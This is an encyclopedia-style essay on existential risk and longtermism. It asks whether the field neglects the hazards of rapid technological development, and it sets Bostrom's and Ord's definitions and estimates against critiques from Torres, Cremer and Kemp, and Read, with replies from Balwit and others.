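# Should existential-risk analysis count the hazards of rapid technological development?

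## Existential risk, longtermism and the place of technology in both

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence; asteroid impacts rank far below them. A small academic field has studied these risks as a group since the early 2000s. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique from inside the field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) report that the field's institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists and that its ideas appear in reports by the UN Secretary-General.

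Most of the dangers that existential-risk researchers list come from technology, yet critics accuse the field of neglecting the hazards of technological development. They argue that researchers look for single threats that could end humanity and pay too little attention to what happens when a society invents things faster than it learns to handle them. Whether this criticism is fair depends a good deal on how broadly the field defines its basic terms.

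### What makes a risk existential

The founding definition comes from *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a region or group, everyone) and by whether the harm is "endurable", meaning that the victims can recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal". For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a region or group, a recession is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can endure it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, so a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

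Harm can be terminal without causing death. Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for the prisoner because it radically reduces their chance of living the life they hoped for. The second half of the definition applies the same idea to humanity.

In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition. The new version, which Cremer and Kemp quote alongside the old one, covers threats of "premature" extinction and of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that "premature" is needed because humanity will die out eventually as the universe runs down, so only an early end can be a catastrophe worth planning against. Adding "desirable" means that a future with impressive machines is not automatically a success, although the 2013 paper also ties potential closely to "technological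 maturity", Bostrom's term for having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines existential risks more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Later in the book, he sorts the possible catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

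One of Bostrom's examples of an extinction risk is an engineered virus with a long latency and a very high death rate, which could spread around the world before its carriers fell ill.

Greaves's example of unrecoverable collapse is an all-out nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never returns. Bostrom suggests that recovery could be harder for the survivors than development was for their ancestors, because earlier generations may have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. He is not sure of this, and notes that surviving records of old technology would make recovery easier.

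In the dystopian case, advanced technology allows a totalitarian regime to take permanent control of the whole world, and most people who live afterwards live badly. This is an existential catastrophe because humanity never escapes the regime, even if the population grows. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an endurable risk, since humanity could eventually recover from it, but adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor.

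Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk, which is only the risk that no humans or descendants of humans survive. It also differs from global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm on a global scale whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if population and institutions recovered within a century. Bostrom likewise does not count a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential, though it might destroy the cities attacked, and Ord excludes even "new dark ages" because they might end. Much of the harm that new technology could do therefore falls outside existential risk, unless it makes some permanent loss more likely.

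Under these definitions, risk also depends on what people can know when they act, which matters particularly for new technology. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because there was some reasonable doubt at the time. On this view, a society that keeps trying things whose effects it does not understand runs existential risks even if every experiment turns out to be harmless.

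### Longtermism and expected value

These authors give weight to permanence because humanity's future may be very long. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable for roughly a billion more years.

According to longtermism, making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks that people have. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast the familiar call to plan decades or perhaps a century ahead with the longtermist's concern for the effects of present choices thousands or millions of years from now. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the stronger claim that what people do today matters above all for its effects on the far future. Thornley, in his *Summary* of their paper, separates a claim about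 value (which actions are best) from a claim about duty (which actions we ought to take). A person could accept the first and reject the second, for instance by holding that morality does not always demand the best.

Longtermism and concern about existential risk usually occur together, but neither requires the other. Ord puts the total existential risk over this century at about one in six, and anyone who accepts that estimate has reason enough to act for the sake of people already alive. A longtermist may think the far future would benefit most from something other than preventing catastrophe, such as better political institutions or, as the economist Tyler Cowen holds, faster economic and technological progress. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) give a mixed list: reducing the risk of extinction, preventing climate change, guiding the development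 of AI, and investing money for later use.

The usual tool for comparing such options is expected value. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that a foundation can pay for one of two programmes. The first will certainly save a million people, so its expected value is a million lives. The second lowers the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-range estimate by Jason Matheney that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still come to exist if humanity never leaves the Earth. The expected gain from the second programme is then

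10<sup>16</sup> × 1/10,000,000 = 10<sup>9</sup>,

or a billion lives, a thousand times as many as the first.

This arithmetic shows why longtermists can care so much about very small changes in probability, and how much they have to assume. With 10<sup>12</sup> future people instead of 10<sup>16</sup>, the second programme would be worth 100,000 lives, less than the first. Nobody can measure a change of one in ten million in the chance of extinction. The calculation also treats creating a future person as worth as much as saving a living one. This follows naturally if what matters is total well-being, but Greaves notes that it is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by what they do to particular people. Such calculations can also assume the benefits of technology before considering its dangers. Cremer and Kemp object that calculations in favour of strong longtermism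 often presuppose continued technological development, happy future people and the settlement of other stars.

Greaves uses expected value to sharpen the definition of an existential catastrophe as well. On the definition that she thinks is close to the best one, it is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In simplified form, the event qualifies if

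E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)],

where E stands for expected value and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α, though she finds 50 per cent reasonable too. Say that the future is worth 100 in expectation, and that immediate extinction would bring this to zero. A regime then seizes the world, with a 95 per cent chance of ruling for ever over a society worth nothing and a 5 per cent chance of falling and leaving everything as it was. Expected value drops from 100 to 5. The loss of 95 passes either threshold, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if rebels win two generations later. A definition that looked only at how things actually turned out would leave everyone waiting for the end of history to find out.

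### Maxipok

Bostrom drew a practical rule from this, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any future without an existential disaster. Suppose one policy has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and leads to a modestly prosperous future if it succeeds, while another has an 89 per cent chance and leads to a much richer one. Someone who follows maxipok chooses the first.

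The rule is easy to confuse with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejects maximin here because no action can remove every chance of extinction. The worst case would always be that the world is about to end, so following maximin would mean choosing whatever is best on that assumption.

If a new technology caused a million accidental deaths without changing the probability of existential disaster, maxipok on its own would give no reason to prevent them. Bostrom would still think these deaths matter, since he offers maxipok as a rule of thumb and says that morality has other aims besides preventing a terminal global disaster. But he also thinks that reducing existential risk should dominate when people act out of concern for humanity as a whole. Followers of maxipok therefore have a strong reason to address a hazard of rapid development only if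 somebody can connect it to a permanent loss.

### A laboratory-made virus

Bostrom recounts a case that shows how technological development might be connected to existential risk. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice as pests altered the mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect humans, but some scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The work soon appeared in the open scientific literature.

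Suppose that a laboratory made a human counterpart and it escaped. Risk analysts would call the virus itself the *hazard*, meaning the source of the harm. How many people it kills also depends on their *vulnerability*, or weakness to the hazard: whether anyone has immunity, whether existing vaccines work against the new strain, and how soon hospitals run out of staff. *Exposure* means being in the hazard's path. A remote island with no visitors may be just as vulnerable as a capital city but much less exposed. Bostrom points out that travel, the food trade and urban living have made it easier for a new disease to reach a large share of the world's population. Some analysts add *response*, meaning the harm that the reaction itself adds. Governments might close their ports and cut off food to countries that depend on imports, or a state might mistake the outbreak for an attack and retaliate.

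Cremer and Kemp credit a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues with applying the first three of these ideas to global catastrophes, and complain that the field has made little use of such alternatives. In May 2021 they counted 24 citations for that paper and 1,046 for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined. The gap is striking, even though Bostrom's papers came out years earlier and Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect.

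Fast technological development can affect every part of an engineered pandemic. Better genetic tools make the virus possible and also help doctors design a vaccine. Cheap flights add to exposure, while quick tests and good communications may keep governments from panicking. A list of existential risks will normally include engineered pathogens but probably not the pace of biotechnology, though that pace affects how soon such viruses arrive and how long anyone has to prepare. In risk analysis terms, rapid invention is at least a *driver* of risk, meaning a process that produces hazards or weakens the defences against them.

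Bostrom and Ord would accept much of this, since neither thinks technology is safe. Bostrom sorts existential risks into four groups, and in each the leading dangers come from human activity. In 2002 he thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. Ord guesses that the risk was about one in a hundred for the whole twentieth century and is one in six for the present one. He expects it to keep rising with each century of technological progress unless people make serious efforts to protect themselves. These numbers are personal judgements, and Ord offers his as open to revision.

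Neither Ord nor Bostrom wants less technology. Ord writes that he is not arguing against it, and traces the problem to "a lack of wisdom" more than to an excess of invention. Without technology, he says, the accumulated risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would doom humanity sooner or later. Bostrom reaches a similar view more directly, because his definition of existential disaster includes a permanent failure to develop. Both see technology as the greatest danger and also the only means of escape, so the speed of its arrival has no obvious place in their accounts. Fast development could be a risk to be counted, a source of risks already counted, or the way out of them.

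## The objection and the four claims it contains

Critics have made this gap into an objection that contains four different claims. Some say that existential-risk researchers care too little about disasters that humanity would survive. Others say that the researchers examine dangerous inventions one at a time and never the process that keeps producing them, or that they define catastrophe in a way that favours technology from the start. The harshest critics think that the future these researchers hope for would cause the disasters they want to prevent. Each claim has its own premises, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

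### Earlier warnings about technology as a whole

The general worry is older than the study of existential risk. In "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the first atomic bombs, argued that industrial societies had long absorbed new technology by spreading over more territory. By mid-century, the effects of new inventions could reach around the Earth, and there was no room left to expand. He expected trouble from deliberate control of the climate as well as from weapons, and did not blame any single invention. He thought useful and dangerous techniques were too closely linked for anyone to ban only the dangerous ones. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and the best he could recommend was patient judgement from day to day.

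The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that the danger of technology lies in its success. When medicine and industry work as intended, more people live longer and consume more, until their combined demands overload the natural world. Someone who looks only for accidents and misuse will miss this, because no machine has failed. The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that modernisation produces risks as regularly as it produces wealth. His examples, such as radiation and toxic chemicals, are often invisible, cross borders easily and are hard to trace to one culprit.

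### Omitted harms

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, opened the current dispute in 2021 with two essays for general readers. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* appeared in the magazine *Current Affairs* in July, and *Against longtermism* followed in the online magazine *Aeon*. Torres had once written a book defending longtermism, but had come to think it might be the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

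The argument about omitted harms has three premises. First, technology can do enormous damage without causing extinction or permanent collapse. Second, damage on that scale deserves great weight in deciding which dangers to prevent. Third, longtermists who judge disasters by their effect on the very distant future give it hardly any weight. Torres concludes that these longtermists have the wrong priorities.

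The main example is climate change, a by-product of industrial technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded existential-risk research, told an interviewer in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself beyond anyone's control. Torres thinks this remark follows from the theory. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000, compared with one in ten for superintelligent machines. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that, as a first step in judging an action, people can often ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. Most of the climate damage Torres has in mind would fall within that period.

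Torres also appeals to the size of the possible future population, citing an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that 10<sup>18</sup> people and digital beings could still live if civilisation never leaves the Earth. About 40 million civilians died in the Second World War, which is one for every 25 billion of those future lives. In the *Aeon* essay, Torres imagines a climate disaster that cuts the population by 75 per cent for two thousand years. Torres writes that, from the longtermist's cosmic point of view, this would matter about as much as a stubbed toe at the age of two matters to a man of ninety.

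Technology can also make the harm look smaller by adding to the benefits weighed against it. Bostrom once argued that economic growth would far outweigh the costs of warming, since world output grew by some 3,700 per cent over the twentieth century and output per person by some 860 per cent. But world output can rise while some people lose nearly everything. Torres replies that growth is no comfort to people in the Maldives, who may lose their country, or to the 18 million Bangladeshis who may have to leave their homes by 2050.

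Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, published the fullest reply, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021). Balwit agrees that climate change will do terrible harm and denies that longtermists are indifferent to it. Someone who calls one crime a genocide and another a murder is not excusing the murder. Balwit also distinguishes where the next donation should go from how society should divide all its resources. Philanthropists were giving between $5 billion and $9 billion a year to climate work, while spending on longtermist causes came to roughly $200 million. A longtermist could therefore want the world to spend far more on the climate and still give to biosecurity.

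This is a reasonable defence of how a small movement spends its money. It is less help to a government deciding whether to license a profitable technology that will probably kill many people but almost certainly will not end civilisation. The government has to decide how much those deaths count, and how much other donors spend does not settle that.

### The disputed quotations

Balwit also accuses Torres of quoting selectively. This matters because much of the evidence for the claim that longtermists dismiss survivable disasters consists of short quotations from Bostrom. Comparing the quotations with the originals supports Balwit on some passages and Torres on others.

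The clearest case is a sentence in the *Aeon* essay, where Torres quotes Bostrom as writing that "priority number one, two, three and four should … be to reduce existential risk". The sentence comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where it begins "For standard utilitarians". The ellipsis replaces only the word "consequently", which is harmless, but nothing marks the missing opening. Torres could answer that the essay criticizes a view rather than Bostrom himself, and that the usual case for longtermism relies heavily on utilitarian premises. Even so, a reader would take the shortened sentence as Bostrom's own advice to everybody, when he was working out what follows from a theory that, as Balwit notes, he does not hold.

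In another paper, *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom describes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quotes this in both essays without the next sentence, which Balwit supplies. There Bostrom says of the collapse and an existential catastrophe that, in our moral attitudes, "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". The omission makes him sound more callous than he was. But calling both outcomes unimaginably bad doesn't help someone who can prevent only one of them decide which to prevent, and Bostrom's maxipok rule gives priority to preventing the existential catastrophe.

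Torres does better with the phrase "mere ripples". In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists familiar dangers, from poisonous foods and car accidents to Chernobyl, the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He says that people learnt to cope with them by trial and error, and that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres adds the Holocaust in brackets after the world wars, which is a fair inference but not something Bostrom wrote. Torres also stops just before a harsher sentence, in which Bostrom says that these catastrophes "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". Bostrom gives no figures for this claim, which is far from obvious.

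The last disputed passage comes from the doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who argued that saving a life in a rich country might do more for the distant future than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. The *Current Affairs* essay quotes most of the passage, including Beckstead's statement that by ordinary standards lives in rich and poor countries matter about equally, and his condition "other things being equal". Balwit replies that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries. When the philosopher Rupert Read repeats the passage in *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, he leaves out the statement about ordinary standards and the condition, and changes "more plausible" to "plausible".

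Torres's habit of moving quickly from an argument to the people associated with it has since drawn criticism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* discusses an acronym that Torres helped to coin for a group of movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The article accepts that the label can explain some of the background to debates in Silicon Valley, but criticizes Torres for rarely taking care to separate that background from what people actually believe.

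Balwit's corrections weaken the portrayal of Bostrom as indifferent to mass death. They do less to weaken the argument about omitted harms, because a person can find a massacre appalling and still follow a rule that gives almost no weight to preventing it.

### The omitted driver

Cremer and Kemp gave the objection its most developed academic form. In *Democratising Risk*, they criticise the "techno-utopian approach", which they say rests on three beliefs: that humans should explore becoming something more than human (transhumanism), that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the far future should decide what we do (strong longtermism). They concede that not every author holds all three, and argue that few other people do. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family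 that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association surveyed in 2007, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of the far future, and they want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

Most of this concerns who decides, but the argument about the omitted driver concerns method. Its premise is that military rivalry, commercial competition and other pressures keep producing dangerous technologies and also weaken the defences against them. Anyone who wants to estimate or reduce the danger must therefore study those pressures. Existential-risk researchers who mainly study the resulting technologies will produce incomplete estimates and overlook some of the remedies.

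Cremer and Kemp call the usual method "hazard-centric" because it typically produces a list of separate hazards, such as engineered pandemics, artificial general intelligence, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. Such a list can miss dangers that arise when hazards interact. Their example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might look survivable when considered alone. But if a nuclear war or a large solar flare stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been masking would return quickly.

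A list of hazards also goes out of date. Suppose an analyst knows of five hazards and gives each a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation this century. If they are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9 per cent. If continued invention adds ten more independent hazards, each with a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation before the century ends, the total rises to 1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or about 14 per cent. Most of that risk comes from hazards that were not on the list. The numbers are hypothetical, but the same would be true of any list drawn up early in a period of rapid invention.

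Cremer and Kemp suspect that people neglect the process because of technological determinism, the belief that human choices can do little to alter the path of technology. They point to Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", according to which people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development stops altogether. Someone who believes this will think dangerous inventions are beyond human control and see little point in studying the armies and companies that produce them. Cremer and Kemp add that if the world really has no choice about developing dangerous technologies, humanity is already in the kind of "lock-in" that longtermists say they dread.

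Cremer and Kemp are unsure whether the determinism is a sincere prediction or a preference. Researchers who work on biological risks often support stopping certain experiments, such as those that make pathogens deadlier or more infectious, but in 2021 Cremer and Kemp found much less willingness to stop or delay work on AI. They suggest that this is because AI is central to the techno-utopian future and the pathogen experiments are not. They mention a more charitable explanation, that bans in biology seem more achievable, and do not find it convincing, but their evidence does not decide between the two.

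"Omitted" is too strong a word for Bostrom. In the first sentence of his 2002 abstract, he writes that "accelerating technological progress" is bringing humanity towards a critical phase. His discussion of nanotechnology also covers a driver of risk, since he describes how two evenly matched rivals could each have reason to build up weapons and then to strike first. He includes "something unforeseen" among the possible causes of extinction because future discoveries may reveal new ways of destroying the world. But he makes these remarks in an introduction or in entries in a ranked list of hazards. The list has no separate entry for the pressure to compete, which could make several of the hazards worse at once.

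### A biased definition

The argument from biased definition begins with the premise that a fair judge of technological progress must be willing to find that less of it would have been better. But Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential catastrophes includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, even one in which development levels off. Anyone who adopts that classification has therefore decided, before looking at any evidence, that a permanent halt would be a catastrophe.

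Cremer and Kemp illustrate it with two futures. In one, a nuclear war soon wipes out humanity. In the other, people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Both are existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, but Cremer and Kemp say many people would probably find it unintuitive to treat them as morally equivalent.

Strictly speaking, the definition does not imply that extinction and permanent stagnation are equally bad, just as calling both a sprained ankle and a severed leg injuries does not imply that they are equally bad. The grouping becomes a problem when it guides decisions, as it does under maxipok. A policy that made nuclear extinction slightly less likely but permanent stagnation much more likely would violate maxipok, however pleasant the stagnation.

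In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre where Kemp also worked, finds that many of the objections to Bostrom "strike true" but that newer accounts of existential risk, above all Ord's, avoid them. Ord speaks of humanity's potential without tying it to machines, and would leave future people to decide what to make of it. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can recognise a threat to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is, and that Ord himself, in describing it, dwells on expansion into space. They think Bostrom is at least more open about his values, which lets readers reject them.

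### Self-defeat

The charge of self-defeat starts from the longtermists' premise that preventing existential catastrophe matters most. If most existential risk comes from powerful new technology, and people who pursue a high-technology future help create that technology, then they may be making catastrophe more likely and so failing by their own standard.

Longtermists supply the evidence for the premise about technology. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of between zero and 0.05 per cent a century for the risk of extinction from natural causes. At a constant 0.05 per cent, humanity could expect to last about 200,000 years. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and at that rate the expected wait for a catastrophe would be six centuries. The comparison is rough, because Ord counts other existential catastrophes besides extinction and does not assume a constant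 risk, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. Torres ends the *Aeon* essay by predicting that technology will probably destroy humanity long before it can save anyone from a far-off natural disaster. Balwit replies that many longtermists would agree.

The disagreement is over what they do about it. Cremer and Kemp describe a trap, drawing on Bostrom's later work on his vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom considers whether a future invention might devastate civilisation by default, for instance by making weapons of mass destruction easy to produce at home. His remedy includes constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps with a wearable device that records what each person does, and police who intervene before any crime occurs. He calls the alternative of giving up the dangerous lines of research "hardly realistic". But an autocrat who controlled such a system could use it to rule permanently,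 and a permanent dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe.

Some readers take Bostrom's proposal as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and presented it in a TED talk that drew over 2.5 million views. In a summary they added when republishing their paper in 2024, they call the field's tendency to recommend harmful responses an existential risk in its own right.

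Read gives a more sweeping version of the objection. He calls himself a long-termist, but argues that what is now called longtermism is helping to preserve the system that created the risks. He says its supporters do this by favouring intrusive surveillance and ever more technology, and by playing down climate breakdown. He wants people to consider "the deliberate reduction of our techno-power", and pictures a future of small local farms in which citizens decide democratically what technologies to develop. His essay is short and offers this future only as a possibility. Read does not compare its dangers with those of the present, and the case for it would depend on answers to questions such as how a world of small farms would stop one region from rearming, or feed everybody after a volcanic winter.

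The longtermists' reply is partly logical. Balwit says that longtermism does not recommend actions that would make the long-term future worse, so the critics have refuted only a simple-minded version of the view. Bostrom had already concluded in 2003 that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace. He calculated that they should accept a delay of more than ten million years in colonising space if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point.

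That is a good answer to anyone who says longtermism requires reckless haste, but not to anyone who says it leads to haste in practice. People who accept a doctrine that recommends caution may still help build a technology because they believe it is coming anyway and hope to make it safer. Balwit says longtermist researchers often work with the safety teams of leading AI companies, and regards this as a way of directing development. The same work might also help the companies move faster. Neither Balwit's argument from logic nor Bostrom's calculation can settle which effect is larger, because that is a question of fact.

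### What a reply to one claim leaves standing

If existential-risk researchers stopped referring to human potential and studied only extinction, nobody could accuse them of counting stagnation as a catastrophe. But they might still list the causes of extinction one by one without asking what produces them, and might still support dangerous projects in the hope of making them safe. They would also neglect survivable harm even more, because they would no longer count permanent collapse or dystopia.

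A public health agency could have the reverse problem. It could weigh every death equally and take no view about the far future, and so avoid the complaints about omitted harms and a biased definition. But if it kept a register of known pathogens and never asked why laboratories were making new ones, it would still overlook the driver of new hazards.

Studying what drives a hazard also doesn't guarantee concern for its victims. An analyst could study arms races in detail and advise governments to relieve only the competitive pressures that make extinction more likely. The analyst would then ignore pressures that led to a million deaths a year but didn't threaten humanity's survival.

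A longtermist who responded to the charge of self-defeat by slowing technological development could increase the omitted harms, because delay also harms people, such as patients who die before a treatment arrives. In Bostrom's utilitarian calculation, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, and the people who would die waiting count for as little as those a reckless invention would kill.

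## What the definition of existential risk includes and leaves out

Longtermists can cite their own estimates to answer critics who say they overlook technology. In the best-known set, from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave his personal probabilities of an existential catastrophe from various causes within the next hundred years. Nearly all of the total comes from things that people have invented or may invent.

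### Ord's estimates

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
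| Total | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. The other human-made risks are permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord lists naturally arising pandemics separately from the natural risks because modern society has changed how diseases start and spread. If the causes are independent, the rows combine to about 18 per cent, close to one in six allowing for rounding. The first four rows make up 98 per cent of the sum.

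The evidence for these figures varies a great deal. For natural risks there is a long record, since *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. Ord argues that this would have been very unlikely if natural risks were high. If the chance of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries in a row is

(1 − r)<sup>2000</sup>.

If r is one in 100, humanity's chance of getting this far was about two in a billion. If r is one in 1,000, the chance was 13.5 per cent, which would make humanity lucky but not absurdly so, and Ord treats this value of r as a rough ceiling. His own figure of one in 10,000 gives a chance of 82 per cent.

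Bostrom had already noticed a weakness in arguments of this kind. People can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, so they will see a record of survival even if most planets like theirs are deadly. The argument is also weaker for existential catastrophes other than extinction. Two thousand centuries of human survival are little evidence of whether an industrial civilisation could recover from collapse, because none has ever had to.

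AI has no comparable record. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's figure relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and they doubt that the survey can show whether AI is an existential risk at all. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains why counting past accidents would not help much either. A trend line of deaths caused by AI would probably point to a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe existing systems, and the worry is about later ones. Any estimate therefore depends on judgement. Suppose that AI able to take over the world has an even chance of arriving this century. Ord's one-in-ten estimate then implies a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it does arrive, and both parts of that calculation are guesses.

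Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as precise, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the stronger claim stated in its title. There is also a statistical reason to be wary of the top-ranked risk. The highest of ten rough guesses tends to be too high, because an upward error helps a guess reach the top.

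The estimates are now dated, since Ord finished the text before Covid-19 and well before ChatGPT. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard projections, and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Human effort had helped bring about the change in emissions, but the narrower range lowered the estimate because scientists understood the climate better, not because anyone had made the world safer.

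Ord thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and the largest funder of work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. For pandemics and AI, he found changes in both directions. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, for example, but risky experiments on pathogens continued. He gave no new numbers, explaining that the old ones were heavily rounded and none had changed much.

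Other estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent among specialists in catastrophic risks and 1 per cent among forecasters with strong records. MacAskill has put the odds of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 3 per cent. Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism, suggests in *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to Balwit, that the chance of extinction in a century is "perhaps between 15 and 25 percent" and will almost certainly grow. That estimate for extinction alone is about as high as Ord's for every kind of existential catastrophe.

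### What a list of hazards does not measure

The estimates show that existential-risk researchers take dangerous technologies seriously, but not how much of the danger comes from the pace of invention or the rivalries behind it.

A national table of causes of death might list heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer. Smoking contributes to all three but has no row of its own. The total is correct without one, and adding a row for smoking would count the same deaths twice. But the table doesn't show how many lives a cigarette tax would save. That requires an estimate of how many people would die if fewer people smoked.

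Ord measures what he calls risk factors, such as war between great powers, in a similar way, by comparing the total existential risk with what it would be if the factor were absent. No one knows how much commercial and military competition raises the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. If it doubles them, to use an invented figure, then without it they would be one in 20 and one in 60, and the sum of the table's rows would fall by about 6.7 percentage points. Competition would then add more risk than any single entry except AI, though the table doesn't list it.

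The row for unforeseen risks comes closest to covering the process of invention. It allows for discoveries that nobody has yet imagined, like the ruinous inventions that Bostrom pictured people drawing from an urn, so the total doesn't go out of date as soon as someone invents a new weapon. But readers can't tell from a single figure of one in 30 what the risk would be if new technologies arrived half as fast.

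Some dangers are also hard to classify. MichaelA lists five things that Ord might have meant by the risk from unaligned AI, ranging from a system that seizes power to one that does exactly what its owners want but makes nuclear strategy less stable. If the latter led to a nuclear war, an analyst could classify the catastrophe under AI, nuclear war or neither. Ord mentions the deliberate misuse of AI and a gradual move into an AI-controlled future, but MichaelA could not tell whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate includes them.

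Ord does discuss drivers of risk. In his 2024 talk, he worried that a race between the largest technology companies would push AI laboratories into riskier deployments and make it harder for them to stop in an emergency. He also said that AI could speed up biology enough to create new risks faster, leaving less time to foresee and respond to them. These pressures are very similar to what the critics want researchers to study, but his estimates can reflect them only as a higher number for AI or for pandemics.

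### Technological maturity

A better way of measuring drivers would still leave the question of what counts as a catastrophe. In his 2013 paper Bostrom recognised four classes of existential catastrophe, which Cremer and Kemp set out:

- humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity;
- humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off;
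- humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed way;
- humanity reaches maturity but comes to ruin before it can realise its full potential.

Every class refers to technological maturity, which is a very high standard. A civilisation that had cured cancer, built cities on Mars and lived on fusion power would still fall short if much greater productivity and control over nature were possible. If it stopped there for ever, it would belong in the second class, along with survivors who never rebuilt after a nuclear war.

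The idea was already present in 2002, when Bostrom divided existential disasters into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. He listed several possible causes, including the exhaustion of resources and a world government, perhaps religious or ecological, that used advanced surveillance to stay in power and stop progress. Another was "technological arrest", in which the technical obstacles prove too great. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, the sudden extinction of intelligent life, and said it should not dominate anyone's thinking unless development slowed substantially.

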